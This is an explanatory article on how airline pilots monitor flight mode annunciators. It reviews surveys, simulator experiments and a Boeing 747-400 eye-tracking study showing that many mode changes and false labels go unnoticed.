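# Evidence that pilots fail to notice flight mode annunciator changes

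## What is a flight mode annunciator, and what are pilots supposed to do with it?

A flight mode annunciator (FMA) is a strip of short text labels, such as HDG SEL or ALT HOLD, that shows which modes an airliner's automatic flight system is in. It usually sits at the top of the primary flight display (PFD), the screen in front of each pilot that shows attitude (the tilt of the aircraft), airspeed, altitude and heading. When the mode changes, a label changes, and the aircraft may then climb, descend, turn or hold its speed by a different rule. Since the 1990s, researchers have used flight simulators, and later eye trackers, to test whether airline pilots notice these changes and know what they mean.

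A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls, what target it aims for and what rule it follows. Victor Riley, a human factors consultant writing in Aviation Today, compared modes to the settings of a universal remote control, where the same power button turns off the television or the DVD player, depending on which device the remote is set to. On the Airbus A320, for example, the mode determines whether a knob sets a rate or an angle of descent.

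### The automation and its modes

The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail. It operates in one mode for roll, which turns the aircraft, and another for pitch, which raises or lowers the nose. In roll, "heading select" turns the aircraft to a compass heading the pilot has dialled in. In pitch, "altitude hold" keeps the aircraft level and "vertical speed" keeps a constant rate of climb or descent. The flight director uses the same modes to display steering cues for a pilot flying by hand, so the FMA also matters when the autopilot is off.

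The autothrottle (Airbus calls it autothrust) sets engine power and has its own modes. In a speed mode, it varies thrust to hold a chosen airspeed. In a thrust mode, it holds a fixed power setting, such as climb power or idle, and the autopilot can then control airspeed by lowering the nose to speed up or raising it to slow down. So the autothrottle controls airspeed in some combinations of modes and the autopilot controls it in others. A researcher quoted in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gave this as an example of how complicated the interactions between modes can be.

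The flight management system (FMS) is the computer that stores the planned route, including any altitude and speed limits along it. When pilots engage lateral navigation (LNAV) or vertical navigation (VNAV), the autopilot and autothrottle take their targets from this computer. VNAV has several modes. On Boeing aircraft, VNAV PTH follows a calculated descent path, while VNAV SPD holds a speed and lets the aircraft leave that path.

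A typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). Aviation Today reported 41 on one airliner, made up of 11 autothrust modes, 17 vertical, 10 lateral and 3 that combine axes. Totals vary with the aircraft and with what is counted as a separate mode. A human factors team at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked airlines about their use of modes for *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (FAA, 1996). None of those that answered used or needed every mode, though each mode had been wanted by at least one airline. There is also more to know than the modes themselves. Riley cited a NASA study that found 289 rules governing the transitions between vertical modes on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. The pilots' training material covered fewer than half of them.

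### Where pilots select modes and where they read them

Pilots select modes on the mode control panel (MCP), a narrow panel just below the windscreen. It has knobs and small numeric displays for targets such as speed, heading and altitude, and buttons for the modes. Pressing a button requests a mode, but the panel doesn't reliably show whether that mode is now controlling the aircraft.

One reason is that on some aircraft types, the FAA team reported, a button lights up whether or not its mode has engaged. On the Boeing 737, according to Flaps 2 Approach's *737 Automatic Flight Systems Summary*, the light means that a pilot has selected the mode and can cancel it by pressing again, not necessarily that the mode is flying the aircraft. The number windows can also mislead pilots, because the altitude target comes from the flight plan in some VNAV modes and from the panel in others. Boeing research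 quoted by Rosenkrans found that some pilots wrongly assumed it always came from the flight plan.

For such reasons, the position of a selector switch is not an acceptable indication of the mode under the US airworthiness rule, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR (the online federal code). Airlines train pilots to read modes from the FMA. Some crews look at the panel anyway, and the FAA team thought the distance between the buttons and the PFD contributed to the habit. Randy Mumaw of Boeing also raised this distance as a concern in *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000).

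On a Boeing 737, the FMA has three columns, which the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* lists from left to right as autothrottle, roll and pitch. The engaged mode, which is in control now, appears in large green letters at the top of its column. An armed mode, which will engage by itself once some condition is met, appears underneath in smaller white letters. For example, if a pilot preparing to land arms the mode that follows the runway's radio beam, its label stays white until the aircraft reaches the beam and then turns green. Other manufacturers arrange the strip differently. The Airbus A320 version has five columns and shows armed modes in cyan, according to FlyByWire's *Flight Mode Annunciator*, the documentation for a simulated A320.

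A mode change is manual when a pilot selects the new mode and automatic when the automation makes the change by its own logic. The FAA team called automatic changes "indirect" and traced them to three origins:

- instructions that the crew programmed earlier, perhaps an hour earlier;
- a limit that the aircraft has exceeded, as when a Boeing flying a VNAV descent goes outside its speed tolerance and VNAV PTH gives way to VNAV SPD;
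- a short transition between two modes that the pilots did select.

In the VNAV case, three letters on the FMA are the only sign that the aircraft has stopped following its programmed descent and will probably miss the next altitude or speed restriction.

To make changes easier to notice, Boeing displays draw a green box around a new label for about ten seconds, in line with FAA certification guidance. The A320 uses a white box for the same length of time. An ordinary mode change does not trigger a sound.

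### A short descent, label by label

Suppose a Boeing 737 is flying level at 10,000 feet with the autopilot and autothrottle on, and a controller clears it down to 6,000 feet. The pilot uses a mode called level change, in which the engines go to idle for the descent and the autopilot holds the airspeed by raising or lowering the nose. (Other Boeing aircraft have "flight level change", and the A320 has "open descent", which works in much the same way.) The FMA would read as follows.

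| What happens | Cause | Autothrottle | Roll | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at 10,000 ft | – | MCP SPD | HDG SEL | ALT HOLD |
| Altitude window set to 6,000 | Pilot (new target, same modes) | MCP SPD | HDG SEL | ALT HOLD |
| LVL CHG button pressed | Pilot | RETARD | HDG SEL | MCP SPD |
| Thrust reaches idle | Automatic | ARM | HDG SEL | MCP SPD |
| Aircraft nears 6,000 ft | Automatic | MCP SPD | HDG SEL | ALT ACQ |
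| Level at 6,000 ft | Automatic | MCP SPD | HDG SEL | ALT HOLD |

The pilot pressed one mode button, and six labels changed. Two changed immediately, and the other four changed later, at three separate moments, without further crew input. This is a routine descent with no malfunctions, so automatic changes are a normal part of flying, and most of them are what the crew wants.

The labels also take some interpreting. The button reads LVL CHG, but those letters never appear on the FMA. MCP SPD can appear in two columns. In the autothrottle column, it means the engines are holding the speed set on the panel, and in the pitch column, it means the aircraft is holding that speed by raising or lowering its nose. When the aircraft nears 6,000 feet, the engines take over control of the speed again. AviationHunt's *B737 Mode Control Panel* lists ALT ACQ among the modes that automatically engage the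 autothrottle.

ALT ACQ, short for altitude acquire, is the mode that levels the aircraft off at the end of the descent. Pilots cannot select it directly, and it lasts only briefly. Someone suggested to the FAA team that displays should drop labels for such modes to reduce clutter. The team disagreed, saying that crews need to know about any state in which the automation might respond differently to their actions. Later FAA guidance to manufacturers, *AC 25.1329-1C* (FAA), gives the same reason for displaying altitude capture.

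A pilot can read every label correctly and still overlook a restriction that the active mode does not follow. Level change takes the aircraft to the altitude set in the panel window, regardless of restrictions in the flight plan. In a February 2007 report to NASA's incident reporting system, reprinted by Rosenkrans, a Boeing 757 captain described an approach for which the first officer had set 6,100 feet and selected flight level change. The aircraft was required to cross a certain point at or above 10,000 feet, but it was at about 9,400 feet slightly before that point when the captain told the first officer to pull up. Nothing in the report suggests that the FMA was wrong or that any mode had changed unexpectedly.

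### What the crew should do

One pilot, the pilot flying, controls the flight path by hand or through the automation. The other, the pilot monitoring, checks that path, usually handles the radio and other duties, and speaks up or steps in if something is wrong. Under current FAA guidance, *Flightpath Management* (FAA, 2022), the pilot flying keeps that role when the autopilot is on, and both pilots are responsible for monitoring.

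In the descent above, the pilot flying would set 6,000 feet, press the button and look at the FMA to confirm that RETARD and MCP SPD had appeared. The pilot would then check that the aircraft was descending at the right speed. Near 6,000 feet, both pilots should look for ALT ACQ and be ready to act if it does not appear. The FAA tells pilots always to check the FMA after selecting a change on the panel, and to check it again after any distraction. Rosenkrans reported that the US airlines' trade association also recommended scanning the FMA deliberately, because so many changes happen without any pilot action.

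At many airlines the crew must also read the new mode aloud from the FMA in a prescribed announcement known as a callout. An FAA advisory committee on airline training surveyed these procedures for *Recommendation 16-3* (FAA) in 2016 and found four general approaches: say each change aloud, point to it, check it silently, or combine these depending on how unusual or critical the change is. Boeing and Airbus both recommended announcing changes but left the details to the airlines, which disagreed about whether announcing every change was worth the extra work.

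It is much less clear how often a pilot should look at the FMA when nothing has prompted a check. Pilots of older aircraft learned a standard order for scanning their dials, but the FAA team noted in 1996 that nothing comparable had developed for electronic displays. Mumaw made a similar complaint in 2000. The 2022 guidance lists nine strategies for monitoring modes, but none specifies how often to check. It is therefore harder to say that a pilot's general pattern of looking was wrong than to say that the pilot missed a particular change.

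### Terms for what can go wrong, and how researchers measure looking

Mode awareness means knowing which modes are active and what they will make the aircraft do. Mode confusion, as defined in a 2003 conference paper quoted by Rosenkrans, occurs when the crew either believes the automation is in a different mode from the actual one and acts on that belief, or does not "fully understand the behavior of the automation in certain modes". The paper attributed the second kind to a poor mental model, or working idea, of how the system behaves.

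An automation surprise happens when an aircraft under automatic control does something the crew did not expect. The FAA team heard about these surprises frequently, and pilots said that "What is it doing now?" was a common question in service.

Pilots can be confused about the mode for some time before anything surprises them. In December 2007, the captain of a Boeing 737-700 reported flying a turn in heading select when the plane hit moderate wake turbulence from another aircraft. The roll mode changed to control wheel steering, in which the autopilot responds to pressure on the control wheel and no longer turns to the selected heading. Neither pilot noticed the new label, or that the plane had gone past its assigned heading, until a controller intervened. The captain estimated the total deviation at about 70 degrees. It is much more ordinary for a pilot to miss a change without being confused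 about anything that matters. A pilot who never glances at ALT ACQ in the descent above will still level off at 6,000 feet as expected, so counting missed labels does not measure how many crews were confused.

Researchers measure where pilots look with an eye tracker, a camera system that records the direction of the gaze many times a second. The eye jumps from spot to spot on a panel and pauses briefly at each, and software identifies each pause as a fixation. Researchers divide the flight deck into areas of interest beforehand and assign every fixation to one of them. Mumaw and colleagues, for example, gave the autothrottle, roll and pitch labels an area each, separate from the airspeed and altitude scales on the same screen. An area's dwell share is the time spent looking at it divided by the total viewing time. If a pilot's fixations on the FMA total 1.2 seconds in a minute of viewing,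 its dwell share is 2 percent. This average describes a pilot's habits over a phase of flight but cannot show whether the pilot looked at a particular change, so researchers also examine the fixations in the seconds after a label changes.

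## What did surveys and simulator studies find before pilots' eyes were tracked?

The earliest evidence came from a questionnaire that Earl Wiener of the University of Miami mailed in 1986, and again a year later, to volunteers at two airlines who flew the Boeing 757. The 757 was one of the first airliners with a "glass cockpit", meaning computer-driven screens and a flight management system. The pilots marked how far they agreed with 36 statements. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, summarised the answers of those with more than a year on the aircraft. About 55 percent agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20 percent agreed that there were modes and features they still did not understand.

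### What pilots reported

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, wanted to know what the surprises were. They put the same two statements to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and asked them to describe as many incidents as they could. Of the 135 who replied, about two-thirds said they still met surprises, and 45 percent agreed that they did not understand some modes and features. Sarter and Woods wrote that the ratings basically replicated Wiener's, but the 45 percent is more than twice his figure. Inexperience probably explains part of the gap, since 54 percent of the pilots new to glass cockpits agreed with that statement, compared with 11 percent of the 19 who had flown one before.

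The descriptions are more useful than the ratings. Pilots complained most about vertical navigation, with 63 complaints, while 54 concerned trouble entering data into the FMS. Another 28 reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. In the most common case, a pilot had selected too steep a climb or descent in vertical speed mode, the airspeed had drifted out of range, and the automation had switched to level change. The aircraft can then climb or descend at a very different rate without further pilot input.

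Some surprises did not come from a missed FMA label. A controller told one crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the pilots did not update the cruise altitude in the FMS. At the point where the descent should have begun, the autopilot, autothrottle and VNAV were all engaged, but the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. The FMA would probably have shown them only that VNAV was on.

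Pilots were giving similar answers a decade after Wiener. Australia's air safety investigators distributed 5,023 questionnaires through airlines in the Asia-Pacific region, and 1,268 came back. In the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998), 61 percent of pilots agreed that automation still took them by surprise. The bureau had reused ten of Wiener's statements and found no significant difference between the two sets of answers. Its questions about modes produced these results:

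- About 80 percent looked at the FMA when they wanted to know what the aircraft was doing.
- About 11 percent did not always know what mode the autopilot, autothrottle or flight director was in.
- 31 percent thought that mode changes could occur without adequate indication.
- 73 percent had at some time selected the wrong mode by accident.

The bureau also asked pilots to describe specific events, and 338 did. About a fifth of the difficulties involved uncommanded or poorly annunciated changes. Pilots wrote that changes between vertical modes were particularly subtle and often went unnoticed for long periods. One complained that VNAV PATH looked too much like VNAV SPEED.

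Only 10 percent of these pilots thought automation had gone too far, so they did not dislike it in general. *Transition to Glass* (Flight Safety Digest, 1999), by Wiener and two colleagues, described similar goodwill among pilots moving to the 757 at Continental Airlines. Ninety-nine of those pilots answered questionnaires at three stages, from the first day of training to about a year into line flying.

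More seriously, pilots can report only the confusion they know about. A pilot who believes the aircraft is in heading select when it is in control wheel steering would honestly agree that he or she always knows the mode. The 11 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how often pilots are wrong, and it may well be too low. The response rates of 15 and 25 percent could bias the results the other way, because pilots who remembered being confused may have been more likely to reply.

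### What pilots knew about their modes

Sarter and Woods also tested pilots directly, first observing ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 during 15 training sessions. Late in the course, one of the crews' most frequent difficulties was keeping track of mode changes they had not commanded. For example, they had to realise that the autopilot had switched to altitude hold on levelling off, and that they had to re-engage a climb mode before the aircraft would climb further.

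The researchers then built an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the problems they had collected. Twenty airline pilots flew it, one at a time, in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen were experienced on the aircraft, averaging about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were about to finish their training. An instructor acted as both co-pilot and air traffic control, and an observer sat behind. During quiet periods, the researchers asked the pilots what the automation would do next or how they would handle a hypothetical event.

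Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or building a holding pattern. The group did much worse on unusual tasks and on questions about how the automation behaves.

| Task or question | Pilots who fell short |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 16 of 20 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the autothrottle labels during takeoff | 15 of 20 could not name both main labels |
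| Say when the go-around mode, for abandoning a landing, becomes available | 15 of 20 did not know the altitude |
| Leave approach mode after the autopilot has captured the runway's radio beams | 7 of 20 knew no way, and 7 more mixed right and wrong answers |
| Explain how the automation holds airspeed in a VNAV descent | 11 of 20 for the path mode, 12 for the speed mode |
| Say where a VNAV descent ends | 8 of 20 for the path mode, 11 for the speed mode |
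| Explain the effect of losing the glideslope, the beam that guides the descent to the runway | 46 percent for a loss above 1,500 feet, 85 percent below |

The takeoff questions concerned the FMA most directly. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle is still moving the thrust levers towards takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they will advance again. At 64 knots, the FMA label changes from N1, a thrust setting, to THR HOLD, and the levers then stay where the pilot puts them. Five pilots expected to see both labels, twelve mentioned only one, and three could not predict either.

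Most of these are tests of knowledge, however. A pilot who cannot predict THR HOLD may still notice it when it appears, and Sarter and Woods did not report whether anyone did. They suggested missed mode changes as one possible interpretation of the results, but they did not count any misses.

Two of their observations bear more directly on whether pilots notice what the FMA shows. In the first, pilots entered a new target but forgot to engage the mode that would use it. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots did this at least once, with 11 omissions in all. Each time, the FMA would presumably have kept showing the old mode.

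The second came on the final descent, when the researchers cut the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indicator and the flight director's steering bars vanished from the attitude display, which also carried the FMA. Some pilots took several minutes to realise this, although Sarter and Woods wrote that they were looking directly at the display. It is a striking observation but a weak measurement. Nobody timed the delays, and without an eye tracker the claim about looking rests on the observer's impression. The pilots had also missed symbols disappearing, which may be harder to notice than a new label with a box around it. (The percentages given for this failure fit 13 pilots better than 20, so some pilots may not have faced it.)

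Sarter and Woods found more problems, and more severe ones, than the earlier surveys had led them to expect, particularly among the experienced pilots. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The researchers suspected that pilots get by with a few familiar modes and so rarely discover the gaps in their knowledge. If so, surveys will tend to understate the problem.

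All of this work used the 737-300. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, repeated the exercise with a full-mission simulation of the Airbus A320, which has more autonomous automation. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. There also appeared to be more situations in which pilots could intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. The researchers thought this might be because the A320's systems act more independently and are more closely coupled. The Australian answers are consistent with this, as 68 percent of Airbus captains reported surprises, compared with 55 percent of Boeing captains. However, the Airbus pilots also had fewer hours on their aircraft.

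Woods and Sarter (1998) summed up their own and related work in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. They concluded that crews generally discover a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. In their view, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilots' mental model has gaps, and the feedback is weak.

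### The wrong descent mode

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already measured how late that discovery can come. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) reproduced the error that investigators suspected in the 1992 crash of an A320 near Strasbourg. The A320's original control panel showed a descent of 3.2 degrees and a descent of 3,200 feet per minute as the same digits, "-32". Pilots set both with the same knob, and a small text label beside the digits named the mode.

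Twelve airline pilots took part. They averaged 9,800 flight hours, but none had flown an A320 or an aircraft with a head-up display, a sheet of glass that shows flight data over the view ahead. In the simulator, this display showed speed, pitch, altitude and vertical speed but no modes. The mode labels, FPA for flight path angle and V/S for vertical speed, appeared on the PFD and the control panel, which were both on a separate screen in front of the pilot and to the right.

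Johnson and Pritchett misled the pilots about the purpose of the study, saying that it concerned landing in poor visibility and that they would measure when each pilot saw the runway and took manual control. They hoped this would keep the pilots' attention on the head-up display and the view outside. On each approach, the pilot called out the autopilot settings, and an experimenter acting as co-pilot typed them in. The first three approaches went normally. On the fourth, the experimenter engaged vertical speed instead of flight path angle, and the aircraft began descending at 3,200 feet per minute, at an angle of about 8 degrees instead of 3.2.

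One pilot immediately saw the nose drop on the head-up display and recognised the wrong mode. Another took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet. Six took control after losing about 2,800 feet, when they were only about 500 feet above the ground and probably too low to avoid hitting it. At 3,200 feet per minute, that is more than 50 seconds of descent. The remaining four took no action before the simulated aircraft hit the ground. (Johnson and Pritchett's own summary puts seven pilots in the 500-foot group, which would make 13 in total.)

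All the pilots saw that something was wrong and commented on the high descent rate. Some asked for speed brakes or a slightly shallower flight path angle, without noticing that the aircraft was in vertical speed mode. Many hesitated because they were confused or thought the chosen angle required such a steep descent.

Of the eight who acted, five named the descent rate as their strongest cue. Two named the head-up display, which showed that the nose had dropped below the flight path, and one named the increase in speed. Johnson and Pritchett suspected that the radar altimeter reading, which appeared at 500 feet, mattered more than the pilots remembered, because seven of them acted soon after it appeared. Only two pilots noticed the mode labels, and both did so after they had acted.

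The experiment is a poor guide to how often airline crews would miss a wrong mode. The pilots were new to the equipment, their instructions drew attention away from the labels, and the co-pilot, who might otherwise have caught the error, had made it. Johnson and Pritchett expected a real two-pilot crew to recognise it sooner. They also noted that none of the 12 pilots checked which mode the co-pilot had selected. The sequence of events is more persuasive than the proportion who missed the error, because most of these pilots saw an alarming descent and worried about it for the better part of a minute without connecting it to the mode.

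This is almost certainly the experiment that Rosenkrans cited in AeroSafety World in 2008, in which 11 of 12 pilots deviated significantly from the intended path although the display had annunciated each mode change normally. Rosenkrans took the figure from an FAA-funded website and named no authors. But the year, the sample and the vertical mode error all match, and Johnson and Pritchett wrote that all but one of their pilots deviated significantly. (Their abstract says 10 of 12, apparently because it does not count the pilot who recovered after 1,500 feet.)

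The article misleadingly describes the mode changes in the MIT experiment as "uncommanded". The co-pilot caused them by selecting a different mode from the one the pilot had just asked for. The pilot therefore had a reason to check the FMA at that moment, which an automatic change would not have provided.

### Had the pilots looked?

By 1996, the FAA human factors team had reviewed accident reports, incident reports and research, and had met airlines, manufacturers and pilots' associations. It heard a "universal message of concern" about mode awareness on every aircraft it considered, including types from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker, which makes it hard to blame a single manufacturer's display. The finding is not fully independent of the studies above, because the team drew on existing research and Woods and Sarter took part in its work. The team also noted that these airliners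 generally had a better safety record than the previous generation.

None of these methods could establish whether a pilot who missed a mode change had looked at the FMA. A pilot in the MIT experiment who never mentioned the V/S label may not have looked at the PFD, may have looked without noticing that the letters had changed, or may have read V/S correctly without realising that it explained the steep descent. The experimenters would have recorded the same late reaction in each case. Asking the pilot afterwards does not establish which happened either, as the uncertainty over the radar altimeter cue shows.

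FlightGlobal quoted Eddie Racca, a human factors manager at Airbus, as saying that reports from the company's instructors indicated that pilots "don't realise the core importance" of the FMA. But most of the pilots in the Australian survey said they looked at it when they wanted to know what the aircraft was doing. Both could be true, because an automatic mode change may give a pilot no reason to wonder what the aircraft is doing. To find out whether pilots noticed such changes, researchers had to record where they were looking when the labels changed, as Mumaw and colleagues later did in a Boeing 747-400 simulator.

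## What did the Boeing 747-400 eye-tracking study find?

In February 2000, Mumaw told a symposium in London that a team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois had finished recording the eye movements of 20 airline pilots. The team wanted to know whether pilots lose track of the automation because they scan their displays badly or because they know too little about the automation to realise what the displays should show. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a pilot who doesn't know what a mode does gains little from looking at its label more often.

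Mumaw ran the study with Nadine Sarter and the attention specialist Christopher Wickens, who both then worked at Illinois. They wrote up the results in a 2000 project report, a 2001 conference paper and a 2007 journal article. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, found only one other study that checked whether airline pilots looked at the FMA after particular mode changes. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, still described the data on how pilots monitor as limited.

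### A flight with planted problems

Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines took part. All flew only the 747-400 at work, so unfamiliar equipment cannot explain their mistakes, although it might explain those in the MIT experiment. Each pilot flew for about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a fixed-base simulator, which reproduces the flight deck but does not move. A member of the research team acted as the second pilot, and someone in another location played air traffic control. The pilots used real airline checklists, procedures and dispatch papers.

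The researchers planted a series of events in the flight:

- a runway change that deleted the takeoff speeds from the FMS, opened a gap in the programmed route and turned one restriction from "at 9,000 feet" into "at or above 9,000 feet";
- a changed altitude restriction on departure that took the aircraft out of VNAV;
- instructions from the controller that took the aircraft off its programmed route, after which the pilot had to re-engage LNAV and VNAV;
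- a new cruise altitude;
- new speed and altitude restrictions for the arrival;
- three false mode labels on the FMA, two in the pitch column and one in the autothrottle column;
- the loss of the glideslope on approach, much like the failure that Sarter and Woods had used in their 737-300 simulation.

Few real flights have so many complications in an hour, so the pilots may have missed more than they would on an ordinary trip. They must also have known that someone was recording their eye movements, which could have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

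After the flight, the researchers tested each pilot's mental model of the automation. They therefore had evidence of where each pilot looked, how the pilot handled the events, and what the pilot knew about the modes.

### How much time the FMA received

Mumaw and colleagues report how 17 of the 20 pilots divided their viewing time. During the takeoff roll, these pilots spent 70 percent of it looking outside. From the climb onwards, they looked mostly at the primary flight display (22 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the phase of flight) and the navigation display (22 to 33 percent).

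The FMA received little of this time, although it sits at the top of the PFD. On an automated approach, pilots spent 14 percent of their viewing time on the attitude display, 9 percent on airspeed, 7 percent on altitude and 2 percent on the FMA. The FMA's share was also 2 percent during takeoff.

That isn't necessarily a fault. Airspeed and altitude can change continuously, while a mode label may stay the same for many minutes and takes only a moment to read. The more telling measure is whether pilots looked at the FMA after it changed.

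### How often pilots looked after a change

For each mode change, the researchers checked whether the pilot had fixated the new label within 10 seconds, which is how long the green box stays on, and within 20 seconds. They sorted the changes into three groups:

- manual changes;
- automatic changes that the pilot could expect from what the aircraft was doing, as when it nears a selected altitude and begins to level off;
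- automatic changes that were less predictable.

*Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), prepared for the Dutch Safety Board after a Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam, gives the 10-second results. Pilots had not looked at the FMA within 10 seconds of 53 percent of manual changes, 45 percent of expected automatic changes and 62 percent of unexpected automatic changes. After 20 seconds, the figures had fallen to 32, 29 and 40 percent.

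| Type of change | Looked within 10 seconds | First looked after 10 to 20 seconds | Had not looked by 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 47 | 21 | 32 |
| Automatic, expected | 55 | 16 | 29 |
| Automatic, unexpected | 38 | 22 | 40 |

Mumaw and colleagues give slightly different 20-second figures of 34, 31 and 40 percent. They cite the 2000 project report, while Dekker cites the 2001 conference paper. Rounding cannot account for a gap of two percentage points. The team may have rechecked some recordings between the two write-ups or changed which ones it included, but neither Dekker nor Mumaw and colleagues explain the difference. It matters little in practice because it is small and leaves the order of the three groups unchanged.

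The results for manual changes are the most surprising in the table. The pilot had just pressed a button or turned a knob and knew that a new label should appear, and FAA guidance tells pilots to check for it. Yet after about a third of these selections, the pilot did not look at the FMA within 20 seconds. Pilots were also slower to check their own selections than to look at automatic changes they could anticipate. Some may have taken the feel of the button, its light or the aircraft's response as sufficient confirmation.

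Pilots missed unexpected changes most often, as one would predict, but the difference was modest. After 20 seconds, they had missed 40% of unexpected changes, compared with 29% to 34% of the other types. The difference may be less reliable than it looks, because neither account gives the number of changes in each group, and all the data came from 20 pilots, so a few inattentive ones could have shifted the percentages noticeably.

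Some of the looks that did occur may have been unrelated to the mode change. A pilot who spends 2 percent of the time looking at the FMA, in glances of 0.4 seconds each (an assumption, not a figure from the study), looks at it three times a minute. If those glances came at random moments, the pilot would fail to look within 10 seconds of a change about 61 percent of the time, and within 20 seconds about 37 percent of the time. The observed figures for unexpected changes were 62 and 40 percent.

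So the green box may have drawn hardly any extra looks to these changes, and pilots may have noticed the new label just because they happened to glance up. This calculation is rough and depends heavily on the assumed length of a glance. With glances of 0.6 seconds, pilots looking at random would miss 72 and 51 percent, and the box would appear to have helped somewhat.

These rates cover only one pilot in each crew, because the second pilot belonged to the research team. They therefore do not show how often both members of an ordinary crew would miss the same change.

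### The Boeing figure of 30 to 40 percent

Writers on flight deck automation often repeat a Boeing statistic on how many annunciator changes pilots miss. In a paper presented in 2004, Daniel Boorman and Mumaw mentioned the green box and then wrote that "Boeing research indicates that 30–40 percent of these changes go undetected." Rosenkrans quoted the statistic from their paper in 2008.

The quoted passage does not name the research, but it very probably refers to the 747-400 study, since Mumaw worked on both and the range matches the 20-second results almost exactly. If so, "undetected" loosely describes what the team measured, which was the share of changes that a pilot had not looked at within 20 seconds.

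The looser wording could overstate or understate how many changes pilots miss. If a pilot who first looks after 25 seconds has still detected the change, as perhaps has one who works it out from the way the aircraft is flying, then 30 to 40 percent is too high. But the figure also counts every change that a pilot looked at as detected, and the rest of the study gives strong reasons to doubt that. The figure also depends on the time limit, since pilots had still not looked at 45 to 62 percent of the changes when the green box disappeared.

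### Three false labels

Three times in each flight, Mumaw and colleagues replaced a correct label on the FMA with one that made no sense for that phase of flight, and left it there for several minutes. They do not list the labels they used, but ALT HOLD during a steady climb would be an error of this kind. The 20 pilots had 60 chances in total to spot a wrong label.

Eleven pilots looked at the first false label, ten at the second and ten at the third. Each label contradicted what the aircraft was doing. The pilot called out the mode as wrong on only one of these 31 occasions and said nothing about it on the other 30.

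Mumaw and colleagues suggest that the pilots may have looked at the label without paying attention to it, or read it without understanding the modes well enough to see that it was wrong. Some may also have noticed the error and said nothing. The manipulation seems to have changed only the display, so the aircraft would have kept flying normally, and a pilot in a simulator beside a researcher might well have assumed that a strange label was a glitch. That could explain a few of the silences, but it is less likely to explain all 30.

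The other 29 occasions are harder to interpret. Each false label stayed up for minutes, far longer than the 20 seconds allowed for ordinary changes, and about half the pilots apparently never looked at it. But the eye tracker did not produce usable data throughout every flight, so it may have missed some pilots' looks.

The test used a false label to check whether pilots compare the FMA with the mode they think they are in. It was not meant to reproduce a likely malfunction. A working FMA does not display false modes, so pilots have good reason to trust it and could go through a career without catching such an error. But they need to make the same comparison when the label is right and they are wrong about the mode, as investigators suspected happened in the Strasbourg crash.

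### The descent that did not start

The false labels had no consequences for the flight, but during the cruise each pilot also ended up in a mode called VNAV ALT, in which the aircraft would not begin its descent when the pilot expected it to.

VNAV ALT is easiest to understand by following how it comes about on a Boeing aircraft:

1. A controller tells the crew to cruise at a lower altitude than the one stored in the FMS, and the pilot sets the new altitude in the MCP window.
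2. The aircraft levels off at the altitude in the window, because VNAV does not fly through it. The FMS still holds the higher cruise altitude. Since the panel and the flight plan now disagree, the pitch label changes to VNAV ALT.
3. The autopilot holds the aircraft level. It would also do so in VNAV PTH, the normal mode for this part of the flight, so the aircraft behaves exactly as the pilot expects.
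4. The aircraft reaches the top of descent, the point where it needs to start down. In VNAV PTH, and with a lower altitude set in the window, it would now reduce thrust and follow the calculated path. In VNAV ALT it stays level until the pilot intervenes.
5. The aircraft is soon too high. Pilots reckon on about three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of descent. At a ground speed of 450 knots, the aircraft covers seven and a half miles a minute, so each minute of delay uses up the distance it needed to lose 2,500 feet.

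The plan that Mumaw presented in 2000 fits this sequence. It included a change of cruise altitude, after which the pilot had to recover both VNAV PTH and the top of descent. A pilot can do this by entering the new cruise altitude in the FMS. The pilot had plenty of time, since the mode persisted in cruise and the only deadline was the top of descent.

Four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in VNAV PTH before that point. Nine others looked at the VNAV ALT label during the cruise and did nothing about it. The remaining seven either never looked or did so while the eye tracker was losing data.

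Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, add that many of the pilots who failed to descend were surprised and could not understand why VNAV had not started the descent. These pilots are unlikely to have recognised the mode and planned to deal with it later. Mumaw and Billman do not say how many of the nine who looked were surprised, so some of those nine may have done so.

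The labels gave pilots little help because VNAV ALT and VNAV PTH differ by three letters, and a pilot glancing up to confirm that VNAV was on would have seen "VNAV" in either case. Nothing in the aircraft's behaviour during the cruise would have alerted them either. Pilots in the MIT experiment had a steep descent to alarm them, but here the first sign of trouble was that a descent did not begin. Dekker cites research showing that people find it very hard to notice things that do not happen.

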